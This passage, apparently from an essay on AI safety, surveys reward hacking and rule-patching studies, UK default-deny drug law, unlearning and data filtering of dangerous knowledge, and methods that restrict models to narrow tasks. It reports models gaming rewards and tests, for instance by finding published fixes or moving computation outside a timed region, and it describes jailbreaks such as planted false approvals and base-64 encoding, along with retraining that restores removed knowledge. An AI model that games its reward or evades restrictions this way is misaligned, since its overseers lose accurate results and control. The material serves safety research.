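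Patches can miss exploits even in a fairly contained domain. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training a model to repair software, where agents sometimes earned their reward by finding the published fix instead of working one out. The developers removed the leaks they knew about, then set an adversarial agent to look for more. It found many routes that they had never seen during training and that their clean-up did not cover. They repeated the process until the agent found no working exploit in any of the environments. That result is encouraging for closed environments that developers control, though a stronger agent might find routes that this one missed. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes two hacks that no earlier model had displayed. In one, the model moved the real computation outside the part of the program that the test timed.

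*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the happiness-drug story. It used 72 simulated sets of rules, including 32 based on real regulations with later amendments removed. A model proposed a strategy, and a simulator scored the outcome. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the system added a plain-language patch to the rules, after which any strategy that violated the patch earned nothing. Nobody asked the model to look for loopholes, but it found the ones behind 61% of the real amendments. In the simulation of US drug-patent law, the first patch matched a reform that Congress passed in 2003, the next ones matched a 2013 court ruling, and later ones matched proposals that are still not law.

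Multiplying the penalties by up to twenty delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many the model eventually found. In five settings, Liu and colleagues extended the experiment from ten rounds to 100. Scores peaked early, but the model kept finding new loopholes, and later ones often reused an old mechanism while complying with the wording of the patches. Many patches had described what an exploit looked like without changing what made it rewarding. When the researchers asked the model to review its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative, so its knowledge of human concepts was a poor safeguard here.

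The set-up favors this result because the simulator rewards outcomes, with a bonus for beating the best score so far, and a regulation's purpose plays no part in the reward. The study therefore shows how patching fails when Yudkowsky's premises hold, but not how often they hold in ordinary training. Liu and colleagues also caution that they tested only a few standard defenses.

### Where patching works

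Christiano did not expect anyone to build a system that maximizes a score minus a list of improvised penalties. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, built something very similar, and it worked fairly well. Their training reward for a response y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of listed faults in y)

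where r_RM is the score from a reward model, which has learned to predict which responses people prefer. So the main goal is a learned one, as Christiano would want, but the penalties are explicit. Every five training steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent responses and can add one fault to the list. The system drops a fault once no response shows it any more.

In a run that trained a counseling model for 200 steps, the list included 20 faults. Rare faults disappeared within a few steps, while the most common ones persisted at low rates. Without penalties, about 60% of replies eventually began with "Okay", and in a parallel experiment on creative writing, nearly every story eventually contained the word "galactic". The counseling model trained with penalties finished at 3.80 on an outside benchmark. The model trained without them peaked at 3.69 and finished at 3.37.

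The patching never finished, though, and the list tended to grow during training. The final score was somewhat below the run's peak of 3.92. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the faults they had discovered, but this did not prevent further hacking. Continual patching worked because each fault was mild and appeared in many responses, and because the reviewer came back every few steps. It would come too late for an agent that wipes a company's records the first time it finds a gap in the list.

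Patches are much more valuable if a model learns a broader prohibition from them. Khalifa and colleagues found that penalizing the hacks they could detect also reduced hacking on coding benchmarks not used in training. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) examined three kinds of hacking: flattering the user, padding answers and gaming code tests. Training a model to game code tests raised its rate of flattery from 36% to 59%, although nothing rewarded flattery. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, detectors trained on flattery or padding scored 0.75 to 0.77 at detecting the other, but detectors transferred to or from code gaming scored only 0.55 to 0.62. Mitigation transferred in the same pattern, so overseers can expect a patch to cover similar faults better than dissimilar ones.

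Models also differ in how far they generalize. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained two open models on known exploits and tested them on 13 new types. Both found about 35% of the new exploits when asked to look for them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 32B did so in less than 5%. The experiment taught models to hack rather than to refrain, but it suggests that developers should not assume a lesson will generalize equally far in every model.

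A single broad instruction is sometimes enough. In 2023, Anthropic researchers trained a model on one written principle, to do what is best for humanity, and it behaved well in a surprisingly wide range of cases. The airline agent described earlier stopped using its cabin-upgrade loophole once the policy explained the rule's purpose. Both examples are evidence against the premise that overseers cannot convey the boundary they have in mind. Liu and colleagues' results support that premise, but their model earned no reward for respecting a rule's purpose.

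### British drug law after 2016

The UK has tried default-deny for drugs. Its Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 controls specified substances and families of substances, and suppliers responded by selling new drugs with slightly different chemistry. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 instead covers any non-exempt substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The exemptions include medicines, alcohol, tobacco, caffeine and food, and ministers can amend the list. The Act bans making and supplying the drugs it covers, but bans possession only for people in custody.

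The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that open sale had largely ended. Police identified 332 retailers that had stopped selling the drugs, and most UK-based websites that sold them had closed or withdrawn them. The share of adults aged 16 to 59 in England and Wales who had used one in the past year fell from 0.7% to 0.4%, and among those aged 16 to 24 from 2.6% to 1.2%. The review found no evidence that the law had harmed trade in exempt substances, and ministers had not needed to amend the list of exemptions, which suggests that default-deny caused few false blocks.

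Other results were worse. Street dealers became the main source, use in prisons continued or increased, and nitrous oxide use apparently did not change. Deaths involving the new drugs fell in England and Wales but rose from 125 to 304 a year in Scotland, though most of the Scottish deaths also involved other drugs. Because the ban covered the whole country at once, the Home Office had no comparison group and could not prove that the Act caused any of these changes.

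One official aim was to end the game of "cat and mouse" with suppliers, and the review concluded that this had apparently failed. A government program identified eight new substances in the year before the Act and eight in the year after, although these counts are too small to support a firm conclusion. A default has little effect on people who are willing to break it, and suppliers still had reasons to modify their drugs. The 1971 Act carried heavier penalties, and other countries still banned particular substances, so a supplier who sold in several countries might still profit from getting around their lists.

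The problem continues with newer opioids. The UK's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD, 2026) reported that suppliers were exploring a family called orphines as alternatives to fentanyls and nitazenes, which governments increasingly control. The 2016 Act already covers orphines, but the council still wanted seven named under the 1971 Act, along with two definitions broad enough to catch variants. The government accepted these recommendations in the Home Office's *Government response to the ACMD's seventh addendum on orphines* (2026). The definitions were difficult to draft because they had to cover dangerous opioids without catching related compounds that are useful as antipsychotic medicines. The ACMD noticed that Germany's existing broad definition left out one branch of the family, and European websites were already advertising a drug from that branch.

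### The worst item on an allowlist

An optimizer restricted to an allowlist still chooses the approved option that scores highest on its goal, and this may be one that the overseers should never have approved. Defendants tried to use an exemption in the UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 in a similar way, arguing that nitrous oxide was an exempt medicine. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument for canisters that were not made for medical use and were supplied purely for recreation. The exemption stayed narrow because a court could consider its purpose.

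One clear advantage of an allowlist over a blocklist is that the worst an AI can do is the worst thing the overseers approved, and they can look for that before the AI finds it. With a blocklist, the worst option may be something nobody has thought of. The advantage is greatest when the allowlist consists of complete, specific actions. A description such as "manage meeting-room bookings" covers more acts as the agent becomes more capable. Individually permitted steps can also add up to a harmful plan, as Liu and colleagues warn.

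Suppose the office agent is allowed only to book free rooms and write to colleagues. It could still reserve every small room and offer them back in exchange for the large one, or send an email every ten minutes to whoever holds the large room until that person gives it up. If the company then caps the number of bookings and emails, it has started a list of forbidden behaviors inside its allowlist.

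## Removing named capabilities from a model

A developer can also use the list to name capabilities to remove from a model, rather than behaviors to forbid. This is attractive because an AI cannot get around missing knowledge by reinterpreting a rule. An AI that finds a loophole in a ban on helping with biological weapons still can't help much if it doesn't know the biology.

Developers can try to remove specific knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning, or keep it out by filtering the training data. Both methods apply a blocklist to capabilities, an approach also called active scoping.

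### Unlearning step by step

Developers begin with two collections of text. The *forget set* contains examples of the knowledge they want to remove, such as papers on what makes a virus more infectious. The *retain set* contains examples of what the model should keep doing well. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) set a demanding goal in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. The model should no longer show or retain anything the forget set demonstrates, and its performance on unrelated tasks should not change.

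Training then adjusts the model's weights, written θ, to make one number as small as possible:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + α × L_retain(θ)

The forget term is small when the model does badly on the forget set. The simplest version, gradient ascent, reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss. That loss measures how poorly the model predicts the next word, so reversing it makes worse predictions count as better. The retain term is small when the model does about as well on the retain set as before. At each step, the training program draws text from both sets, calculates a small change to the weights that would reduce the sum of the two terms, and makes that change. After training, the developers test the model on new questions from the areas the two sets cover.

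The weight α sets how much the developers care about useful abilities compared with dangerous ones. How much it matters depends on whether the two overlap inside the model. As a toy example, suppose the dangerous knowledge sits in one component, and unlearning disables a share d of it. Let the forget term be (1 − d)² and the retain term k × d², where k measures how heavily the useful abilities depend on the same component. The total is then smallest when

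d = 1/(1 + αk)

If the useful abilities don't need the component, k is 0 and training disables all of it for any α. If k is 1, an α of 1/3 disables three quarters of the component and an α of 3 disables one quarter. No value of α both removes the dangerous knowledge and spares the useful abilities.

Some abilities appear in neither set. The developers intend the model to keep them, but neither term of the loss measures them, so unlearning can damage them without anyone noticing.

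### RMU, WMDP and what replaced them

Much of the research on unlearning dangerous knowledge grew out of a 2024 project by Nathaniel Li and colleagues. They released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, and an unlearning method called RMU. The questions cover weapons-related knowledge that is harmless enough to publish. For biology, they also supplied a forget set of 24,453 papers and a retain set of 66,360.

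RMU works on activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it reads. Its forget term pushes the activations for dangerous text toward a random direction, so later parts of the network can make little use of them. Its retain term holds the activations for harmless text close to their original values.

Circuit breaking has a similar two-part loss, but it turns the activations for dangerous text at right angles to their original directions. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used circuit breaking as its main baseline because an earlier comparison had found it the most resistant to attempts to undo it. However, Barez and colleagues point out that a small amount of further training can restore many unlearned abilities.

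The benchmark is also dated. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, where random guessing scores 25%. Three language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the answer choices alone, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped those questions. They also made a second version that scores each possible answer separately, so that a model cannot compare the options. To test computer security skills, evaluators now often ask a model to carry out an attack rather than answer questions about one.

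Filtering has since produced stronger results than either unlearning method, at least for knowledge of a whole scientific field. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers turned to filtering because models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first and longest phase of training, and that knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

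### Filtering before training

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They wanted the models trained on filtered data to know as little as possible about the topics in WMDP's biology section.

They first had a larger language model pick out technical terms from 15,231 papers in the forget set, which gave them a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data. The filter removed the rest, about 34.5 million (8%) of the 410 million documents in the main phase.

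The two main versions of the filter differed only in the final phase of training, which used more specialized text. The strong filter again removed every document that the blocklist flagged, 9.4% of the total. In the weak filter, a classifier, which is a small model trained to recognize the unwanted topics, reviewed the flagged documents and removed only those it rejected, 5.0% of the total. It rejected a document if any part had a probability score above about 1%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed most of the doubtful documents among those the blocklist flagged.

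| Training data | Dangerous knowledge, multiple choice | Dangerous knowledge, answers scored separately | General abilities, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25% on both tests of dangerous knowledge. The filtered models scored about that on the test that scored each answer separately, but higher on the multiple-choice test, possibly because they could still exploit patterns in the options. Their general abilities hardly suffered, and filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

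O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50% on the public version of the test, so it had limited knowledge to begin with. Larger models learn more from each document, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether such models would need more extensive filtering.

The filter also blocked many harmless documents. In a test that included ordinary web pages, the list of terms caught 98% of the relevant documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. Even the weak filter discarded a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that ended early because of COVID-19, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. The general scores don't show any effect from this, but O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks don't measure.

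The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on the forget set for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with circuit breaking, and better than earlier safeguards, which had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking quickly lost its effect even when the models were trained on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. The same text left the filtered models' scores unchanged, which suggests that the knowledge was absent from them rather than suppressed.

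The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many. Anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. O'Brien's team expects obtaining good training material to be the greater obstacle, since Nathaniel Li's team spent more than $200,000 to make the WMDP datasets and tests.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to go beyond filtering by adding documents containing false biology to the training data, hoping to make the real facts harder to learn. This often raised the models' scores on tests of dangerous knowledge instead, perhaps because the models became more familiar with the subject and could guess better.

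Filtering gave no protection when the prompt contained the relevant information. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set. The filtered models did well on these questions when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them resist answering even with the abstract, but no defense stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

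This matters less when the text comes from a search engine, because the user could have searched for it directly. It could even be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, which could give trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology and withhold it from everyone else. That would put a default-deny rule on top of the filtered model.

Casper and colleagues find filtering more durable for entire fields of science or engineering than for niche scientific topics or tendencies such as writing toxic text. They also cite a study of gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, in which filtering was ineffective, though developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to compare them properly. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on precise facts, such as details about a virus, because a model needs particular documents to learn them, while tendencies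 such as rudeness require no precise knowledge.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Breaking into software requires some specialized facts, but it also draws on skills that every good programmer has. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot reported trying to remove this ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it was about to publish.

Moonshot noticed that its model was getting steadily better at exploiting security flaws as the later stages of training grew, though nobody had set out to teach it this skill. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the many used for reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

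Moonshot compared the released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a version trained without the removal of hacking skills. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts per task to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. Their predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

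The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

The most natural explanation is that skill at attacking software largely follows from skill at writing it. A model that can read unfamiliar code, find the mistake in it, use the right tools and recover from failed attempts has most of the skills the test requires. Moonshot wanted to keep those skills and succeeded. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a demanding test of coding agents, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5.

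The comparison is inconclusive, however. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so whatever K3 had learned about attacks was probably still there, and the additional training may have made it easier to use. The removal may also have missed some relevant material. To tell these explanations apart, Moonshot would have to train a model from scratch without the material, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology.

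According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot wanted only to keep its published weights from pushing the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks. The removal made a difference by that standard, because K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash (85.7% on the same test) and would have scored above it otherwise.

The released model is still strong at hacking in absolute terms. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well on them as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range. Someone worried about what attackers can download will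 care more about the model's absolute performance than about the 9.5 points.

### Dual-use knowledge and harmless parts

Barez and colleagues had argued in January 2025 that such difficulties should be expected. Much dangerous knowledge is *dual-use*, meaning it has both good and bad uses. A security team has to understand an attack to find the weakness before a criminal does. Moonshot itself defends open models by arguing that they help organizations check old software that rarely gets a security review. If so, part of the hacking ability it removed would have been useful to defenders. In the toy formula, k is large, and no choice of α avoids the loss. Casper and colleagues still list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open problem for data filtering.

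A model may also assemble a harmful result from harmless parts. Suppose developers remove every training document that describes how to make a certain poison. The model may still be able to work out a method, because it knows general chemistry, has seen the poison's structure in a medical textbook, and is good at planning. The airline agent's loophole also combined harmless parts, but here the parts are pieces of knowledge, and developers can't remove general chemistry without ruining the model for chemists.

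Removal can also redirect a model toward another dangerous option. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that loses its knowledge of one way to make a harmful substance and turns to another that uses different ingredients. Yudkowsky predicted the same pattern for patched goals.

The chemistry examples are arguments rather than experiments, and the evidence since then is mixed. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did not infer enough of the missing biology from the general biology they retained to answer the test questions. But those models were small, and the test measured recall. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred general knowledge from related information scattered through their training data, and they consider it an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge this way from data that passed a filter. A more capable model can presumably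 infer more from the same data, so a list that was adequate for one model may be too short for its successor.

Unlearning can also damage more than the capability it targets. O'Brien and colleagues left one well-known method out of their comparison partly because earlier tests found that it made models less fluent and harmed unrelated abilities. Barez and colleagues add that unlearning can interfere with a model's robustness, and that the losses can accumulate when developers combine several safety methods.

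They consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning. A person who asks a company to delete personal data can point to particular records, so the company doesn't have to work out what else a model might infer, as it would when removing knowledge of virology. Even then, the company can show only that the data is probably gone, while the law tends to treat data as either deleted or not.

### Capabilities that nobody listed

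Better methods could keep a model from easily relearning what was removed, and could avoid removing other knowledge by mistake. Even with a perfect method, the developer would still have to decide what to put on the removal list. Training only on approved data would replace that task with deciding what data to approve.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on examples of text to keep and text to remove. The text to keep included WMDP's forget set for cybersecurity, which Nathaniel Li's team had already singled out as dangerous. This was sensible, because O'Brien's team was studying biology and wanted a precise filter, but even a flawless version of that filter would have preserved the cybersecurity material. An ability that no team has thought of is even harder to filter out, because no forget set exists for it.

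Dual-use knowledge is a separate problem. The developer has listed the ability but hesitates to remove it because it also has legitimate uses. The perfect eraser would not solve this problem either. To remove hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro, someone would have to define where debugging becomes hacking, and people disagree about that.

Moonshot knew to remove hacking because it had a test for hacking and saw the score rise. If the same training had produced another dangerous ability that Moonshot did not test for, Moonshot would have released it with the weights. Broad testing therefore has to come before the removal.

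Unlearning works on a finished model, so a developer can remove a newly discovered capability at any time, though the removal may not last. Filtering that capability out of the training data means training the model again. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' small models took about five days to train on 128 high-end chips, and a leading model takes far more computing. A company that keeps its weights private can block the capability by other means while it retrains, but a company that has published its weights cannot recall the copies, so its list of capabilities to remove has to be complete on the day of release.

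## Keeping only named capabilities

A developer can list what a model should keep, rather than what to remove, and then remove or disable everything else. This is passive scoping, the default-deny approach to capabilities. For the office agent, the list might include reading English, searching calendars, booking rooms and writing emails. Passive scoping would remove or disable knowledge of virology and any dangerous ability the company has never heard of, since neither is on the list.

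The AI researcher Stephen Casper, who later worked on *Deep Ignorance*, argued for this approach in 2023. Developers can test for a failure only if they think of it, and can fix it only if the test brings it out. Casper worried about failures that escape this process, such as a hidden trigger planted in the training data, a model that pretends to share its developers' aims, or a kind of misuse nobody has tried yet. Some of these failures would require abilities the model doesn't need for its job. If the model lacks those abilities, the failure can't happen or does less damage, even if nobody foresaw it. Casper accepted that many systems need broad abilities, but didn't accept that any system needs every ability. For example, an image generator can be useful without being able to make fake pornography of real people.

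The argument doesn't cover harm a model can do with the abilities it keeps. An agent that can write emails can pester a colleague into giving up a room, and passive scoping won't prevent that unless the company takes away email.

### Curated data, forgetting and distillation

Casper's simplest passive method is to train a model from scratch on only approved data. This allowlist keeps a document out until someone has a reason to include it. The filter in *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, removed less than a tenth of the documents and let the rest through. A model trained on an allowlist lacks any ability it never had a chance to learn, though a capable model may still work some of it out from the approved material.

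A developer who already has a general model can fine-tune it (train it further) on a narrower task and hope that it forgets the rest. Researchers usually treat forgetting as a fault and have developed ways to prevent it. Casper suggested running some of those methods in reverse. But studies Casper cited found that fine-tuning changes a large language model's behavior while leaving most of its underlying knowledge in place, so the unwanted abilities are usually only suppressed.

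In distillation, a new model learns to copy a larger one. If it copies only the larger model's outputs on the approved task, it is unlikely to learn anything else. Whether an ability is absent afterwards depends on what the new model had learned before distillation, since Lee and colleagues found that a copy that had previously learned a skill relearned it quickly. Casper expected distillation and other ways of compressing a model to remove abilities outside the chosen task, but noted that nobody had systematically studied them for this purpose.

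Casper also proposed tests of whether such a method works. Suppose the company wants its office agent to be unable to write malicious software. The agent should fail whether someone asks in plain English or in a language with little training data. It should still fail after a little further training, when the prompt includes relevant technical papers, and under jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Researchers who examine its activations should not find the knowledge there. The agent should still book rooms as well as before. Finally, the method has to work better than the simplest alternative, which is to tell the model to pretend it doesn't know.

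### Filtering a model's internal features

Hernandez's MIT thesis, *On Passive-Scoping as a method for Large Language Model Robustness to Jailbreaks* (2025), bases the case for passive scoping on least privilege, a principle long used in computer security to guard against unidentified threats. Hernandez argues that researchers have paid too little attention to passive scoping after training, by editing a model's weights or activations.

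Its own method uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any time, and to rebuild the activations from that list. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something recognizable, such as a topic or a grammatical form.

A filter can use these features as an allowlist. In the simplest design, the developer runs examples of the approved task through the model and records which features become active. When the model is in use, the filter sets every other feature to zero before rebuilding the activations. If a user asks the office agent about explosives, the chemistry features never reach the later layers, because they were inactive in the room-booking examples. The filter removes them even if the developer never considered that someone might ask about explosives.

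Such a filter can block too much or too little. A feature needed for a rare but legitimate request may not have appeared in the examples, so the filter blocks it. A feature for giving step-by-step instructions probably did appear, so the filter keeps it, even though it would also help with a harmful request. The rebuilt activations also always differ slightly from the originals, which can make the model somewhat worse even at its approved task.

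Hernandez found that the filters increased safety compared with prompting and with LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged. Hernandez also acknowledged that the filters "leave room for improvements". The model still has the filtered ability, and because the filter sits between the model's layers, anyone with the weights can run the model without it. The filter is attractive to a company that keeps the weights private because it applies to every prompt, including jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

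### Teaching a model to refuse everything else

Most companies that want a narrow assistant ask a general model to refuse irrelevant requests. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024), a study from IBM Research, compared ways of getting models to refuse such requests. It used three open models, Mistral, Granite and Llama, each with seven or eight billion weights. The researchers sorted public language tasks into categories such as judging the sentiment of a review, summarizing news and working out the result of a described program. They approved some categories, trained the models to refuse others, and then tested them on categories in neither group. Training usually used 2,048 approved requests and 2,048 irrelevant ones.

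The simplest method was a standing instruction to answer only approved requests, and the other methods all added to it. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to answer approved requests correctly and to reply "I cannot answer that" to the others. Preference training showed the model both replies and rewarded the appropriate one. A probe, a small classifier, controlled whether the model answered, based on its activations. Circuit Breakers, which O'Brien and colleagues used as a baseline for biology, disrupted the model's activations for unapproved requests.

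In one experiment with Mistral, Yunis and colleagues approved six categories of language task and used mathematics and program execution as examples of what to refuse. The unfamiliar requests were question answering and general tasks such as writing a recipe.

| Method | Approved requests refused | Mathematics and programs refused | Unfamiliar requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
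| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Supervised fine-tuning refused almost no approved requests and gave the best answers to them, scoring 0.46 out of 1 compared with 0.25 for the instruction alone. But it let through 72% of unfamiliar requests, more than the instruction alone did. The probe stopped nearly all unfamiliar requests but also refused almost one in five approved ones. When the researchers reversed the roles, approving mathematics and programs and training on six categories to refuse, supervised fine-tuning stopped 52% of unfamiliar requests, the probe 93% and Circuit Breakers 96%. Results varied a lot between tasks, so small differences between methods mean little.

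Results depended heavily on how varied the examples of irrelevant requests were. Yunis and colleagues approved only sentiment analysis and drew 2,048 examples of requests to refuse from a growing number of categories. Circuit Breakers did relatively well when there were few categories, but supervised fine-tuning became much stronger as categories were added. The total number of examples stayed the same, so the improvement came from variety. Most methods worked with as few as 128 examples. Circuit Breakers were hard to tune, and small changes in the amount of training could change their results a lot. The researchers therefore recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe unless varied examples are hard to get.

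The company's rule may be "only sentiment analysis", but the model learns where that category ends partly from the requests its developers chose to refuse, so the method resembles a blocklist. Developers can easily collect a broad sample of irrelevant requests, which helps if the company's main concern is a shopping assistant that writes poetry. The sample will not include abilities that nobody has thought of, and the best available estimate of what happens to those abilities comes from the results for unfamiliar requests.

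The choice of refusal examples mattered even for narrow boundaries. Yunis and colleagues approved a single summarization task and trained the model to refuse other summarization tasks. All the trained methods learned that distinction. But when trained to refuse only other summarization tasks, Circuit Breakers did very poorly at refusing completely different requests, even though those were further from the approved task.

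Yunis and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts, for example by inserting a false instruction that approved the forbidden category, or by holding an approved exchange first and then changing the subject. Circuit Breakers and the probe held up better than the other methods, but none came close to perfect. When the researchers encoded their requests in base-64, a way of writing text as a string of letters and digits, no method reliably produced refusals. The replies were mostly generic phrases or meaningless strings, however, so the lack of refusals overstates how well the attack worked.

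None of these methods removes the ability. The probe doesn't alter the model. Fine-tuning and preference training mainly changed how Mistral processed the end of a prompt, which may be why attackers could find gaps. Circuit Breakers changed the processing throughout, and a blocked model often produced gibberish, such as one word repeated. Gibberish looks more like a lost ability than a polite refusal does, but O'Brien and colleagues found circuit breaking easy to undo with further training.

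Delcourt, Baek, Hernandez and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on two Llama models, with one and three billion parameters. The approved questions covered science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Instructions were unreliable and often made the models worse at approved questions, while fine-tuning lowered accuracy on other subjects only modestly. Simple probes distinguished approved questions from others more than 90% of the time. The models had little knowledge to lose, since they initially scored only 33% and 48% on the approved subjects, where guessing scores 25%. The probe result is more informative because it depends on recognizing a question's subject rather than answering it.

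Delcourt and colleagues add a practical argument for default-deny. People disagree about which outputs are unacceptable in general, so no list of them will satisfy everyone. But an organization knows what it built its assistant for, and can set limits based on that purpose without settling the disagreement.

### A guarantee for answers outside the domain

Tests like IBM's give the rate at which a model refused some particular prompts, and an attacker can always try another. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, give a guarantee that holds for every possible prompt. Their method, VALID, uses a large general model L and a small guide model G, which learns only from text in the approved domain. It works as follows:

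1. L reads the user's prompt x and proposes an answer y, which is N tokens long.
2. The system calculates L(y|x), the probability that L gives this answer to this prompt, and G(y), the probability that G would produce the same text without seeing any prompt.
3. If L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), the user receives the answer. The developer chooses k, and a smaller k is stricter.
4. Otherwise L tries again, up to T times in all, and then the system declines to answer.

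The system can therefore output y only if L(y|x) is below the limit in step 3, and it has at most T chances to do so. If M is the whole system, it follows that for every prompt x

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side. An attacker can write a prompt that makes L likely to explain tax fraud, but G does not take the prompt as input.

Suppose a medical chatbot has k = 6 and T = 1, and consider a ten-token answer about tax fraud. The guide was trained only on medical text and gives each token a probability of about 1/1,024, so G(y) is 2^(−100). The bound is 2^60 × 2^(−100) = 2^(−40), or about one in a trillion. For a medical answer of the same length, the guide might give each token a probability of 1/32. The bound is then 2^10, which has no effect because it is above 1. Lowering k to 4 would tighten the bound on the tax answer to 2^(−60), but it would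 also limit the medical answer's probability to about one in a thousand.

The bound applies to one exact wording. If the same advice on tax fraud could be worded in a billion ways, each with a bound of one in a trillion, the bound on giving the advice in some form would be only about one in a thousand. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list every forbidden answer, let alone add up their bounds, so they take a finite sample of answers from outside the domain and choose k so that none of them has a bound above a threshold ε. They suggest that a service that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one such answer a year needs an ε of about 10⁻⁹. That threshold limits each sampled answer separately, so together they could still appear more than once a year.

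Like IBM's study, this method uses a sample of forbidden text, but only to help set the threshold. The guide learns only from approved text. An answer on a subject missing from the sample still has to be probable under the guide, and most such answers won't be.

The experiment on medical questions used a Llama model with eight billion weights and a guide about a fortieth of its size. Without restrictions, the large model answered 73.4% of the questions in a standard medical test correctly. The system's score fell to 66.7% with ε at 10⁻⁵. With the stricter guarantee of ε at 10⁻¹⁰, it fell to 47.7%, about a third fewer correct answers than the large model gave without restrictions. The guide was much worse at the task on its own, so it could not have replaced the large model.

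Because the guide doesn't use the prompt, it can also approve an answer that belongs to a different question. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax chatbot that replies "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower. The guide also captures little of a text's meaning and often can't distinguish a sentence from its opposite, so the guarantee doesn't cover bad advice within the approved domain. L keeps all its abilities, and someone who obtained its weights could run it without the guide, so the guarantee is useful only to a developer who controls the whole system.

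### Whether a general skill can be cut to a task

A model that really lacked everything outside its task would pass more of Casper's tests than a filtered or supervised one. But it may be impossible to make a good one if doing a narrow task well depends on abilities that seem unrelated to it. Today's best programming models also know about Roman history and home cooking, and it isn't obvious how much of that they could lose without getting worse at programming.

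Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied this with an artificial puzzle. A small network received a string of 64 ones and zeros and had to compute whether the number of ones in certain positions was odd or even. It also had to learn which positions counted. Each of four simple tasks used its own four positions, and a combined task used all sixteen. Of the 40 networks trained on the simple and combined tasks together, 27 learned the combined task within two billion examples, compared with none of the 40 trained on the combined task alone.

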